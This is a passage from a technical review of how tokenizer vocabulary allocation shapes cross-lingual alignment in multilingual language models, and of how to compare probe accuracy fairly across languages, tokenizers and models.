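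### Alignment in earlier layers

For English and German, the first layer to reach a score of 0.90 came earlier the more vocabulary German had.

| Languages in the tokenizer | 419 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer with MEXA of at least 0.90 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

A shift of three layers is nearly a fifth of the model's depth. The experiment changed the tokenizer but kept the language the same, so unlike the correlations between fertility and performance across languages, it is causal evidence that vocabulary allocation can move an emergence layer.

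The 419-language tokenizer seems mostly to delay high probe scores to later layers rather than prevent them. The largest gap between it and the five-language tokenizer was in layers 0 to 8, and scores in layers 9 to 15 were high with both. The exact layer where scores cross 0.90 is a less reliable measure, because all four models cross it at depths where their scores are already close together. If the score rises by 0.02 per layer there, a difference of 0.06 moves the crossing by three layers. The average over layers 0 to 8 does not have this problem. For German, French and Arabic, this average was higher with the two-language tokenizers than with the 419-language one, although for French it hardly changed between 20 languages and five. The advantage of the two-language tokenizers appeared within the first two to five billion training tokens and lasted to the end of training.

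Chinese was an exception, as its alignment fell when the tokenizer went from five languages to two. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that a fairly small set of characters covers most written Chinese, so additional vocabulary goes increasingly to tokens of several characters, which help alignment less. They suggest that alphabetic languages can still gain meaningful word parts. This would explain why alignment stops rising, but not why it falls. Each condition had only one training run, so the fall could also be due to chance.

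The logit lens gave similar results for the models' answers. Von Rad and colleagues recorded the first layer at which it returned the token that the model eventually produced, in translation and in questions about facts. The five-language tokenizer moved this layer forward by about 0.2 to 2 layers compared with the 419-language one, and the effect was especially clear for translation involving Arabic. However, the two models may have to produce different tokens, because one tokenizer may have an entry for the whole answer and the other only for its first few letters. The method also reads the answer at the end of the prompt, so it doesn't show when the model finished assembling any particular word.

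Detokenization could cause both delays. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained smaller models on the same five languages and traced which internal features led to a prediction. Even a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of text in each language often split Arabic words into small fragments, and the layers up to layer 3 of a 12-layer model mostly reassembled them. This evidence comes from individual examples, but the depth of this reassembly is similar to the few layers that Busigin and Pinter found for long splits in Llama 2.

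### More text for the same number of tokens

A tokenizer that suits a language splits its text into fewer tokens, so a model trains on more text for the same token budget. Von Rad and colleagues' models trained on 20–48% more text with the five-language tokenizer than with the 419-language one, depending on the language. More text makes a model better, and a better model might align languages earlier for reasons unrelated to how the tokenizer splits their words.

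To check this, they took 80 checkpoints, which are copies of the bilingual models saved during training, and fitted a regression that in simplified form is

alignment = a + β × log(allocation) + γ × quality

where a is a separate baseline for each language pair and allocation is the vocabulary allocation of the language paired with English. With the number of training tokens in place of a quality measure, β was 0.33. It fell to between 0.24 and 0.26 when they used either the model's loss on the other language or its accuracy on facts. About three quarters of the effect therefore remained among checkpoints of equal quality.

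Von Rad and colleagues call this a robustness check, not proof. The 80 checkpoints come from only 16 training runs, and checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they were computed by resampling individual checkpoints. On the other hand, the correction may be too strong, since a model with a better tokenizer reaches a given quality in fewer training steps and so has less time to develop alignment.

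Giving every model the same text would be more direct, but the models could then train for very different numbers of steps. For this reason, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained the 14 models in *TokSuite*, which differ only in their tokenizer, on equal numbers of tokens. The amount of text therefore varied: 100 billion tokens corresponded to about 100 gigabytes with single bytes as tokens and 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's tokenizer. Von Rad and colleagues did compare their monolingual models' losses after equal amounts of text. For Arabic, the advantage of the five-language tokenizer shrank from 0.034 to 0.028 bits per byte, so most of it did not come from training on more text.

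### Higher alignment without more transfer

If English and German sentences look alike to a model from an earlier layer, we might expect German to benefit more from the English training text. Von Rad and colleagues measured this benefit, called cross-lingual transfer, as

transfer = (L_mono − L_bi) / L_mono

Here L_mono is the loss on German text of a model trained only on German, and L_bi is the bilingual model's loss on German text after the same number of German tokens. Both losses are in bits per byte, so token length does not distort them. If L_mono is 0.80 and L_bi is 0.79, transfer is 1.25%, meaning that English helped. The table gives percentages averaged over the four language pairs.

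| Languages in the tokenizer | From English into the other language | From the other language into English |
|---|---|---|
| 419 | −0.19 | −2.76 |
| 20 | −0.69 | −3.08 |
| 5 | −0.68 | −2.43 |
| 2 | −0.65 | −2.29 |

Neither column differs significantly between tokenizers (p = 0.42 and p = 0.07). Adding English helped French most, made little difference to German and harmed Arabic and Chinese. This order was the same with every tokenizer. The languages that share a script with English did better even when every language was tokenized well, so poor tokenization of the others does not explain the difference. But the margins of error are nearly half a percentage point, so a smaller effect of the tokenizer could have gone unnoticed.

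The French and Arabic models stored facts in more similar places across their two languages when they used a two-language tokenizer instead of the 419-language one. Von Rad and colleagues switched off the 100 neurons most important for a fact in one language and measured the damage to the same fact in the other. They divided this by the damage from switching off the other language's own neurons for that fact, after subtracting from each figure the damage from switching off neurons for a different fact. For French, this ratio was 0.34 with the 419-language tokenizer and 0.56 with the two-language one. Arabic showed a similar gain, with ratios of 0.10 and 0.33, but the ratio for Chinese hardly changed.

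"Transfer" can also mean learning a task in one language and performing it in another, which depends strongly on whether the languages share tokens. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 small bilingual models. They kept every split the same and varied only whether a token that occurs in both languages had one vocabulary entry or two. After training on English questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the models with shared entries got 74.6% right in Spanish and 63.3% in Chinese. Without any shared entries, accuracy fell to 42.7% and 36.4%, compared with 33% for guessing.

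Shared entries also made the hidden states of tokens with similar meanings more alike across languages. Some of the three-layer shift in the German result could come from this sharing, because a tokenizer trained on fewer languages changes which tokens English and German share as well as how finely it splits words. Sharing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Arabic has far fewer tokens in common with English and its alignment also rose.

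### An earlier null result

Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček (2023), in *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling*, concluded that vocabulary allocation does not affect how well a model matches sentences with their translations. They trained models on six languages with four tokenizers, and their two measures of allocation correlated with matching accuracy at only 0.08 to 0.24. But they compared sentences only at the output layer. Von Rad and colleagues argue that the 2023 study therefore missed the effect, which is largest in the first half of the network.

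The explanation is plausible but untested. Limisiewicz and colleagues' models had eight layers, 150 million parameters and two-way attention, any of which could affect the results. Repeating the sentence matching at every layer of those models would show whether the explanation is right.

Limisiewicz and colleagues also trained linear probes for part of speech, so their study comes closest among these experiments to testing word attributes. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for two standard tokenizers and one that gives each language a separate vocabulary of 20,000 entries.

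| Part of speech (F1) | Unigram | BPE | Separate vocabularies |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.9 | 87.4 | 86.7 |
| Turkish | 46.9 | 52.1 | 52.5 |
| Chinese | 29.3 | 62.2 | 60.6 |
| Average of six languages | 57.1 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

The tokenizer changes what a probe can read, even when the training text is the same. Excluding Chinese shrinks the average gap between Unigram and BPE from 11.8 points to 7.7. Finer splitting does not explain the Chinese scores, because the separate vocabularies produce shorter Chinese tokens than Unigram does (1.56 characters against 1.84) and still score twice as high. The probes read only the first token of each word, and only at the output layer, so they provide no evidence on the last token or on emergence layers.

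### One run per model, and languages with plenty of text

Von Rad and colleagues trained each model once, at a single size. For *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers, repeating the training for five of the tokenizers with different random seeds. In all 31 languages, how well a model predicted text varied more between tokenizers than between seeds, which makes it less likely that the loss differences in the bilingual models are noise. But alignment may vary more from run to run than loss does, and one run is weak evidence for effects as small as a shift of a single layer or the dip for Chinese.

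All five languages in the bilingual study have plenty of training text, but more vocabulary may not help a language that has little. When Meister and colleagues gave the languages with the least text the largest shares of the tokenizer's training data, the models predicted those languages worse. Tamil received the largest share, and its loss rose by 0.267 bits per byte, or by 0.14 when the model never read the same document twice. Meister and colleagues suspect the models had too little text to learn good vectors for the added tokens. A better-suited tokenizer might therefore bring signals forward in German but not in a language such as Amharic, unless the training text also grows.

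### Probing words in the released models

MEXA compares whole sentences, and the logit lens results concern answers. Neither measures whether a probe can read an attribute at the last token of a word. But von Rad and colleagues have released their checkpoints, so that experiment could be run without new pretraining.

A researcher could run the 419-language tokenizer and the English-German one on the nouns of a German treebank. Some nouns would have fewer tokens with the second tokenizer, and others would have exactly the same tokens with both. The researcher would then train linear probes on the last token at each layer of the two bilingual models, using the same training nouns for both, and compute

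effect = (B_fewer − A_fewer) − (B_same − A_same)

where A is accuracy in the model with the 419-language tokenizer and B is accuracy in the other model. The subscripts refer to the two groups of nouns. Some invented accuracies illustrate the calculation.

| German nouns | 419-language tokenizer | English-German tokenizer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer tokens with the second tokenizer | 78% | 88% | 10 points |
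| Same tokens with both | 90% | 93% | 3 points |

The unchanged nouns improve by three points because the second model is better overall, so the change in splitting accounts for the other seven. This subtraction also makes it less of a problem to have only one run per model, since a lucky run would tend to raise both groups' scores. It works best if the groups are similar in frequency and neither scores close to 100%. Short, common nouns are the most likely to keep the same tokens, so the researcher would have to choose the comparison nouns carefully.

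The researcher can also match the amount of text. If the second tokenizer packs 25% more German text into each token, its model has trained on about as much German after 16 billion tokens as the other has after 20 billion, so the researcher can compare those two checkpoints.

If detokenization causes the delay, its length should depend on the attribute. Whether a noun refers to a person usually depends on the whole word, so probes should detect this some layers later with the 419-language tokenizer. A plural ending is often visible in the last token of the word, so probes should detect it at nearly the same layer with either tokenizer. Equal delays for both attributes would point to a more general cause than assembling words.

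Researchers could use two other collections to test whether the answer holds beyond one pair of models. *Tokenizer ablations* contains 220 models trained on the same documents in the same order with 94 different tokenizers. In Altıntaş and colleagues' 14 models, a shared token starts with the same vector in every model whose vocabulary includes it, which removes one source of chance differences. Their training text includes Turkish, where a noun can carry several suffixes and a probe could test for the stem as well as the ending.

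## Comparing probe accuracy fairly across languages and models

Few researchers can train two models that differ only in their tokenizer. Most have to compare existing words, languages and models, so whether the comparison is fair depends on what they hold constant. To choose what to hold constant, they need to work out which factors affect which others.

### Causes of splitting that also affect probes

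The amount of training text in a language affects both how the tokenizer splits its words and how well the model learns them. A tokenizer trained on little Ukrainian has few merges for Ukrainian letters. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) reports that Ukrainian takes 2.66 tokens per word on average, 15–18% more than related Slavic languages, and that training corpora contain two to six times less Ukrainian than Polish. The model also gets fewer examples of each Ukrainian word, so a probe might do worse on Ukrainian even if the tokenizer left every word whole. Word frequency has the same two effects within a language, since common words get their own tokens and appear more often in training.

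Word structure can affect probe accuracy in opposite ways. Long strings of suffixes lead to more tokens per word, but a final suffix also makes some attributes, such as case in Finnish, easy to read at the end of the word.

A language's script can change how its words are split, even when the tokenizer's training text stays the same. Before merging anything, a tokenizer cuts text into chunks according to the type of each character, and it never merges across a cut. Nepali writes many vowels as signs attached to a consonant, and a rule that accepts only letters cuts the word at each sign. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* trained two tokenizers on identical text, with 65,536 entries each, and changed only this rule. Nepali fell from 4.78 to 1.58 tokens per word, while English barely changed (1.28 to 1.30). Script may also affect decodability because languages that share a script with English can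 share tokens with it.

Splitting words into subword tokens separately affects how well probes can decode information, most clearly by delaying the signal. A raw difference in probe accuracy between two languages mixes this effect with all the others.

### When to adjust for fertility

To estimate how much token count itself affects probe accuracy, the researcher should adjust for training text, frequency, word structure and script. Adjusting for something that splitting changes and that in turn affects accuracy, such as how closely the hidden state matches that of the intact word, would remove part of the effect.

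Someone who wants to know how far to trust a probe in Amharic should not adjust its accuracy for fertility. Heavy splitting is one of the ways a model handles Amharic badly, and an adjusted figure would estimate how accurate the probe would be if the model split Amharic words less.

Adjusting for fertility makes sense when asking whether a gap would remain if the tokenizer split both languages equally. For example, a researcher might ask whether Turkish grammar is harder for a model to represent, apart from its effect on tokenization. Fertility is then a mediator, a step between the cause and the result, and the adjusted gap estimates the part of the effect that does not pass through fertility. The estimate that fertility accounts for about 60% of the Chinese layer delay is an answer to this kind of question.

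Strictly, fertility is a confounder only if it affects both the supposed cause and the result. For example, it is a confounder when a researcher tests whether probes do worse on longer inputs, because splitting words lengthens the input and may also weaken the signal at each word.

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) treated fertility as a possible mediator. For 31 languages, they computed the vector in Qwen3-32B's hidden states that separates its default assistant behavior from role-playing. This vector was longer and more similar to the English one in languages with a larger share of web text. It was shorter and less similar in languages with higher fertility, so they put web share and fertility into one regression. The table gives standardized coefficients for web share in the 26 non-English languages that put spaces between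 words.

| Outcome | Web share alone | With fertility added | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector | 0.917 | 0.826 | 90% |
| Similarity to English | 0.828 | 0.649 | 78% |

Fertility therefore seems to explain little of the link between web share and length, and perhaps a fifth of the link with similarity. Both estimates depend on how closely a language's share of the web matches its share of the training data. Qwen3's Chinese developers probably used a larger share of Chinese text than the web contains. Yoo and colleagues averaged hidden states over all tokens in a response, so their result does not directly apply to probes on a word's last token.

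### Same accuracy, different mix of words

Suppose that probes score 0.90 on unsplit words and 0.75 on split words in both language A and language B. The tokenizer leaves 70% of the test words whole in A but only 20% in B. The raw accuracies are

A: 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.855

B: 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.78

The gap of 7.5 points comes entirely from the mix of words. To remove it, a researcher can compute accuracy separately at each token count and average the results with the same weights in every language:

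standardized accuracy = Σₖ wₖ aₖ

Here aₖ is the accuracy on words with k tokens and wₖ is the weight of that group. With equal weights for unsplit and split words, both languages score 0.825.

Now suppose that the probes do worse in B within each group as well.

| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit words | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Split words | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Raw accuracy | 0.855 | 0.724 | 0.131 |
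| Equal shares | 0.825 | 0.775 | 0.050 |

Reweighting removes about eight of the 13 points. The remainder depends on the weights, at 4.6 points with A's shares and 5.6 with B's, which is a reason to publish each group's accuracy as well as the average.

Two groups, split and unsplit, may still be too few, because a split word can have two tokens or six. Suppose the probes score 0.78 on two-token words and 0.66 on words with more tokens in both languages. If 75% of A's split words have two tokens but only 25% of B's do, the probes average 0.75 on A's split words and 0.69 on B's. Separating two-token words from those with more tokens removes this six-point gap, leaving only the four-point gap among unsplit words.

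Nayeem and colleagues point out that fertility, the average number of tokens per word, cannot distinguish splits required by a language's structure from splits caused by poor allocation of the vocabulary. Where a database of word structure exists, researchers can also separate splits that keep the root whole from splits that break it.

### Matching on frequency

A probe that is equally accurate in languages A and B on split words and on unsplit words might still do worse in B on words of the same frequency rank. Suppose the tokenizer leaves the most common 70% of words whole in A but only the most common 20% in B. B's unsplit words are then more common, relative to their language, than A's. Its split words are too, because they include many mid-frequency words that would be whole in A. Comparing the languages within each group therefore favors B.

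Matching on frequency prevents this, but it can discard most of the data. Garí Soler and colleagues used only words in the narrowest frequency range that kept enough pairs of every type. This left 13,175 of 67,500 pairs of nouns with one meaning, and only 240 of 5,000 pairs of unsplit verbs with several meanings. BERT still did worse on most groups with split words, though the unsplit nouns remained more frequent within the range. Pairing each split word with the unsplit word closest to it in frequency would be stricter.

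The counts should come from the model's training text if it is public. A general word list is a weaker substitute, and the number of people who share a name is weaker still, because a common name can be rare in print.

Lesci and colleagues avoided matching by comparing strings just inside and just outside the vocabulary limit. The same design would work for a probe, measuring its accuracy instead of the probability the model gives the string. But it needs many strings, since their estimates were unstable with windows of fewer than 500 and became stable with at least 1,000 on each side of the limit. Many strings near the limit are fragments to which a word probe does not apply.

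The design also requires knowing which entries the tokenizer would have added next. Developers rarely publish that list, so Lesci and colleagues trained their own tokenizers and models. Their estimate strictly applies only to strings near the limit. However, the trend on either side was almost flat, which suggests the estimate may hold somewhat further away.

### Splitting the same words in other ways

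Matched words still differ in meaning, length and spelling. Busigin and Pinter, in their work on canonicity, removed those differences by running the same word through the model both whole and in pieces. But Lesci and colleagues object to comparing a word under two tokenizations, because the model saw only one of them in training. A drop in accuracy could therefore come from the unfamiliar token sequence as well as from the split.

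One check is to compare the artificially split words with naturally split words of the same frequency and token count. If probes do equally well on both, unfamiliarity probably matters little. If they do much worse on the artificial splits, the drop in accuracy from artificial splitting overstates the effect of ordinary splitting.

This control is useful within one language and one model, but less so for comparing languages or models. Ghosh and Jyothi found that random splits of the same text lowered performance far more in some languages than in others. The loss also depends on model size. On questions about a passage, Qwen3's relative loss was 14.6% with 4 billion parameters, 12.0% with 8 billion and 10.8% with 14 billion. A larger drop in Hungarian than in English, or in a small model than in a large one, may therefore show only that the model handles unusual input less well.

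### Training words, test words and layers

As the classifier for "carry" suggested, a probe trained mostly on unsplit words can fail on split ones even if their hidden states contain the property. Using equal numbers of training words at each token count prevents this. It also helps to train separate probes on split and unsplit words and test each on both groups. If only the probe trained on split words succeeds on split words, their hidden states contain the property but encode it differently than those of unsplit words.

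The labels also need to be balanced within each token count. Otherwise a probe can guess the label from the token count, as with men's and women's names. In Garí Soler and colleagues' test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, "same" was the right answer for 48% of the pairs with no split word and 73% of those with two. A rule that always answers "same" would therefore appear to work far better on split words. An and Rudinger's balanced set of names avoids this problem.

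Related items must not appear in both the training and test data. When Busigin and Pinter trained their probe for successful assembly, they kept all the splits of each word in the same set. Otherwise "poor" could have appeared in training under one split and in the test under another. An attribute probe needs the same precaution for inflected forms of a word, unless the researcher wants to measure memorization.

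Probing every word at the same layer can make information seem missing when it only appears at a later layer. In Garí Soler and colleagues' data, pairs with zero, one and two split words usually peaked at different layers, so they picked the best layer for each type. This can inflate accuracy, because the highest score among many layers is partly due to chance, especially in a small group. With 40 test words and a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone moves the score at any one layer by about six points. Choosing the layer on one set of words and reporting accuracy on another avoids this inflation.

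### Baselines without the hidden state

A probe's accuracy means little unless we know how accurately simpler information predicts the same labels. Three baseline probes test for the shortcuts that splitting creates. One receives only the word's token count, another only its length in letters, and a third only the lookup vector of its last token. If the token-count baseline reaches 65% on a gender task, a score of 70% from the main probe is very little evidence that the model encodes gender.

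Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can hide information that the hidden state adds. In a hypothetical set of 100 nouns, the last piece shows whether the noun is plural in 70 cases. The hidden state at some layer shows it in 60, including 20 where the last piece doesn't help. Subtraction gives −10, even though the hidden state adds information about those 20 nouns.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a fix. They train one probe on the baseline and the hidden state joined together, and another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros:

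gain = performance[baseline, hidden state] − performance[baseline, zeros]

In the example, the joint probe can get 90 nouns right and the baseline 70, so the gain is 20 nouns. The gain measures what the hidden state adds to the baseline, and it doesn't shrink when the hidden state lacks information the baseline has.

The choice between plain subtraction and conditional probing can change conclusions about layers. With subtraction, information about part of speech appeared to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, an English model similar to BERT. Using conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues found that only the part already available in the input vectors faded, while the rest remained readable much deeper in the model. In ELMo, an older model with two layers above its input vectors, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave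 0.22 and 0.20, a decline half as large. For names and sentiment, the trend in RoBERTa was the same with both methods.

Hewitt and colleagues used the word's input vector as the baseline, averaging the pieces' vectors when a word was split. If the baseline were the last piece's input vector, the gain over it would estimate what the model has added at the end of a split word. This baseline would suit Li and Subramani's probes well, because the last piece alone was enough to identify so many of their words.

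### Parallel words and a regression

Probes trained on German and Turkish treebanks are tested on different words, often from different kinds of text. A parallel word list, in which each item has a translation in every language, keeps the meanings the same. It also defines what counts as one word in Chinese or Thai. Without that definition, fertility can fall below 1, as it does in Gubler's counts per character. If an item needs two words in one language, the researcher should drop it from every language's list.

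Parallel word lists work well for properties of meaning, such as whether a noun refers to a person. They work less well for grammar, because English has no counterpart to most Turkish cases. A word and its translation can also differ in frequency, so the analysis still has to account for frequency.

A mixed-effects regression can handle several of these factors together. Its unit is a single test word, and it predicts the probability p that the probe gets this word right:

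log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ log₂(tokens) + β₂ log(frequency) + β₃ length + β₄ log(data) + u_language + s_language log₂(tokens) + v_item

The first five terms are the same for all words and languages. β₁ is the effect of doubling the token count, and "data" is the amount of training text in the language. The term u_language lets each language have its own level of accuracy, s_language lets splitting matter more in some languages than in others, and v_item allows for meanings that are hard in every language. If β₁ is −0.6 and the probe has a 90% chance of getting a word right as one token, that chance drops to 83% when the word is split into two.

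This version estimates the effect of splitting. Leaving out the token terms would instead estimate the total gap between languages. Splitting can raise probe accuracy for one grammatical attribute and lower it for another, so for grammar it is better to fit a separate model for each attribute or add a term for whether the last token contains the relevant ending.

Leaving out the other predictors makes the slope hard to interpret. Lundin and colleagues used fertility as the only predictor of accuracy in 16 African languages. Fertility explained from 0% to 52% of the variance, and less than 10% in 14 of their 50 regressions. In elementary mathematics, it explained 52% for Aya 23, a multilingual model, and 2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences in tokenizers and in training data may both contribute to this spread, and a regression on fertility alone cannot separate them.

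Testing many words does not make up for testing few languages. Guo and colleagues estimated how grammatical distance between languages affects the match between models and brains, with random effects for participants and brain regions. The standard analysis gave a coefficient of −0.41 with p below 0.005. When they resampled whole languages instead of treating participants as independent evidence about languages, p rose to 0.031 and the 95% interval ran from −0.78 to −0.09. With only three languages to resample, even this result probably understates the uncertainty.

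### When the words do not overlap

Every one of these comparisons needs split and unsplit words that are otherwise alike. In symbols, each combination of language, frequency, length and attribute has to satisfy

0 < P(split | language, frequency, length, attribute) < 1

Where fertility is high, this condition often fails. Take 1,000 invented nouns in language B, of which the tokenizer leaves 200 whole.

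| | Unsplit | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Common nouns | 190 | 100 |
| Rare nouns | 10 | 700 |

A researcher can compare the two groups among common nouns, but the unsplit group has only ten rare nouns, so an accuracy of 80% on them would have a margin of error of about 25 points. These ten are also unusual. A rare noun might stay whole because it is very short, is a loanword with its English spelling, or is a string that is common inside other words. If these ten got half the weight, as in the reweighting above, a few unusual words would represent hundreds of nouns.

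A regression does not solve this problem, because it produces a coefficient only by assuming that splitting has the same effect on rare nouns as on common ones. Before training any probes, the researcher can count the words in each cell to see where the data can support a comparison, and then restrict the claim to common nouns, which make up 290 of the 1,000 words here.

Artificial splits run into the same limit in the nine languages that Ghosh and Jyothi left out of their main analysis, because Qwen3's tokenizer leaves hardly any other way to split the text. For such languages, it may be better to use a second model whose tokenizer keeps more words whole. The two Nepali tokenizers show how much overlap a change of tokenizer could create, if someone trains models with them.

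### From one model to another

BERT's tokenizer keeps a name like "Nancy" whole but GPT-2's splits it, so a difference in probe accuracy between the two models on that name may come from the tokenizers. Testing only words that both tokenizers split in the same places removes that explanation. Matching only the number of tokens is not enough, since sh|own and show|n both have two tokens but Llama 2 handles them very differently.

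Tokenizers agree most often on short, common words, so if a comparison keeps only the words that both tokenizers split the same way, accuracy on these words may be a poor guide to accuracy on the words they split differently. The other tokens in the sentence can also still differ between the models. Reporting accuracy on the excluded words alongside the shared ones would show whether the two models' ranking depends on the selection.

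To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers often use relative depth, the layer number divided by the total. Li and Subramani did so for models with 12 to 48 layers. However, the same relative depth can correspond to different stages of processing in different models. Busigin and Pinter found that assembly takes place in the first 6–30% of layers, depending on the positional encoding, so at 10% depth one model may have finished while another has barely started. It is safer to measure the delay between split and unsplit words in layers within each model, then compare the delays across models.

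Models from one developer also tend to resemble each other, so 20 models may amount to only a few independent cases. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) dealt with this when comparing 21 models from five families. They ran 1,012 parallel sentences in ten languages through each model and computed four measures of how much the languages share representations. They then correlated each measure with how well the model performed tasks in other languages after training on them in English.

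The study held the number of parameters constant with a partial correlation to rule out model size as the explanation. To rule out differences between model families, it shuffled performance scores within each family and checked whether the real correlation exceeded those from the shuffled scores. One measure, based on whether a token's nearest neighbors come from other languages, correlated with performance at 0.90 and passed both checks. The other three measures each failed at least one of the study's checks.

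Their results are also a reason not to compare cosine similarities between models. In the six models for which they list figures, the average similarity between two random hidden states ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. A similarity of 0.9 between a split word and its whole form could therefore be above average in one model and below average in another. Similarly, Busigin and Pinter set the gap between successful and failed splits separately for each model because the spread of canonicity differs between architectures.

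For two of their measures, Holmström and colleagues sampled 10,000 tokens per language to control for fertility. This gives each language the same number of data points, but not the same number of words. In a language with three tokens per word, the sample amounts to about 3,300 words, and most of the data points are pieces of words. A fair comparison of word probes would use the same number of words in each language and take the last token of each word.

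### What to report

Much of this takes little work, because a researcher who has trained the probes already has most of the figures. The table lists what a reader needs to judge a published comparison or redo it with other weights.

| Figure to report | Problem it exposes |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer, and what counts as a word | Fertility in different units |
| Test words per language, token count and label | Missing overlap, uneven labels |
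| Accuracy and margin of error at each token count | A gap due only to the mix of words |
| Source of the frequency counts and range kept | Rarity mistaken for splitting |
| Number of training words at each token count | A probe fitted to unsplit words |
| Accuracy at every layer, and how the layer was chosen | A delay mistaken for a loss |
| Baselines for token count, length and last piece | Shortcuts |
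| Number of languages and model families | Too few independent cases |
| Words excluded, and why | A result that holds only for easy words |
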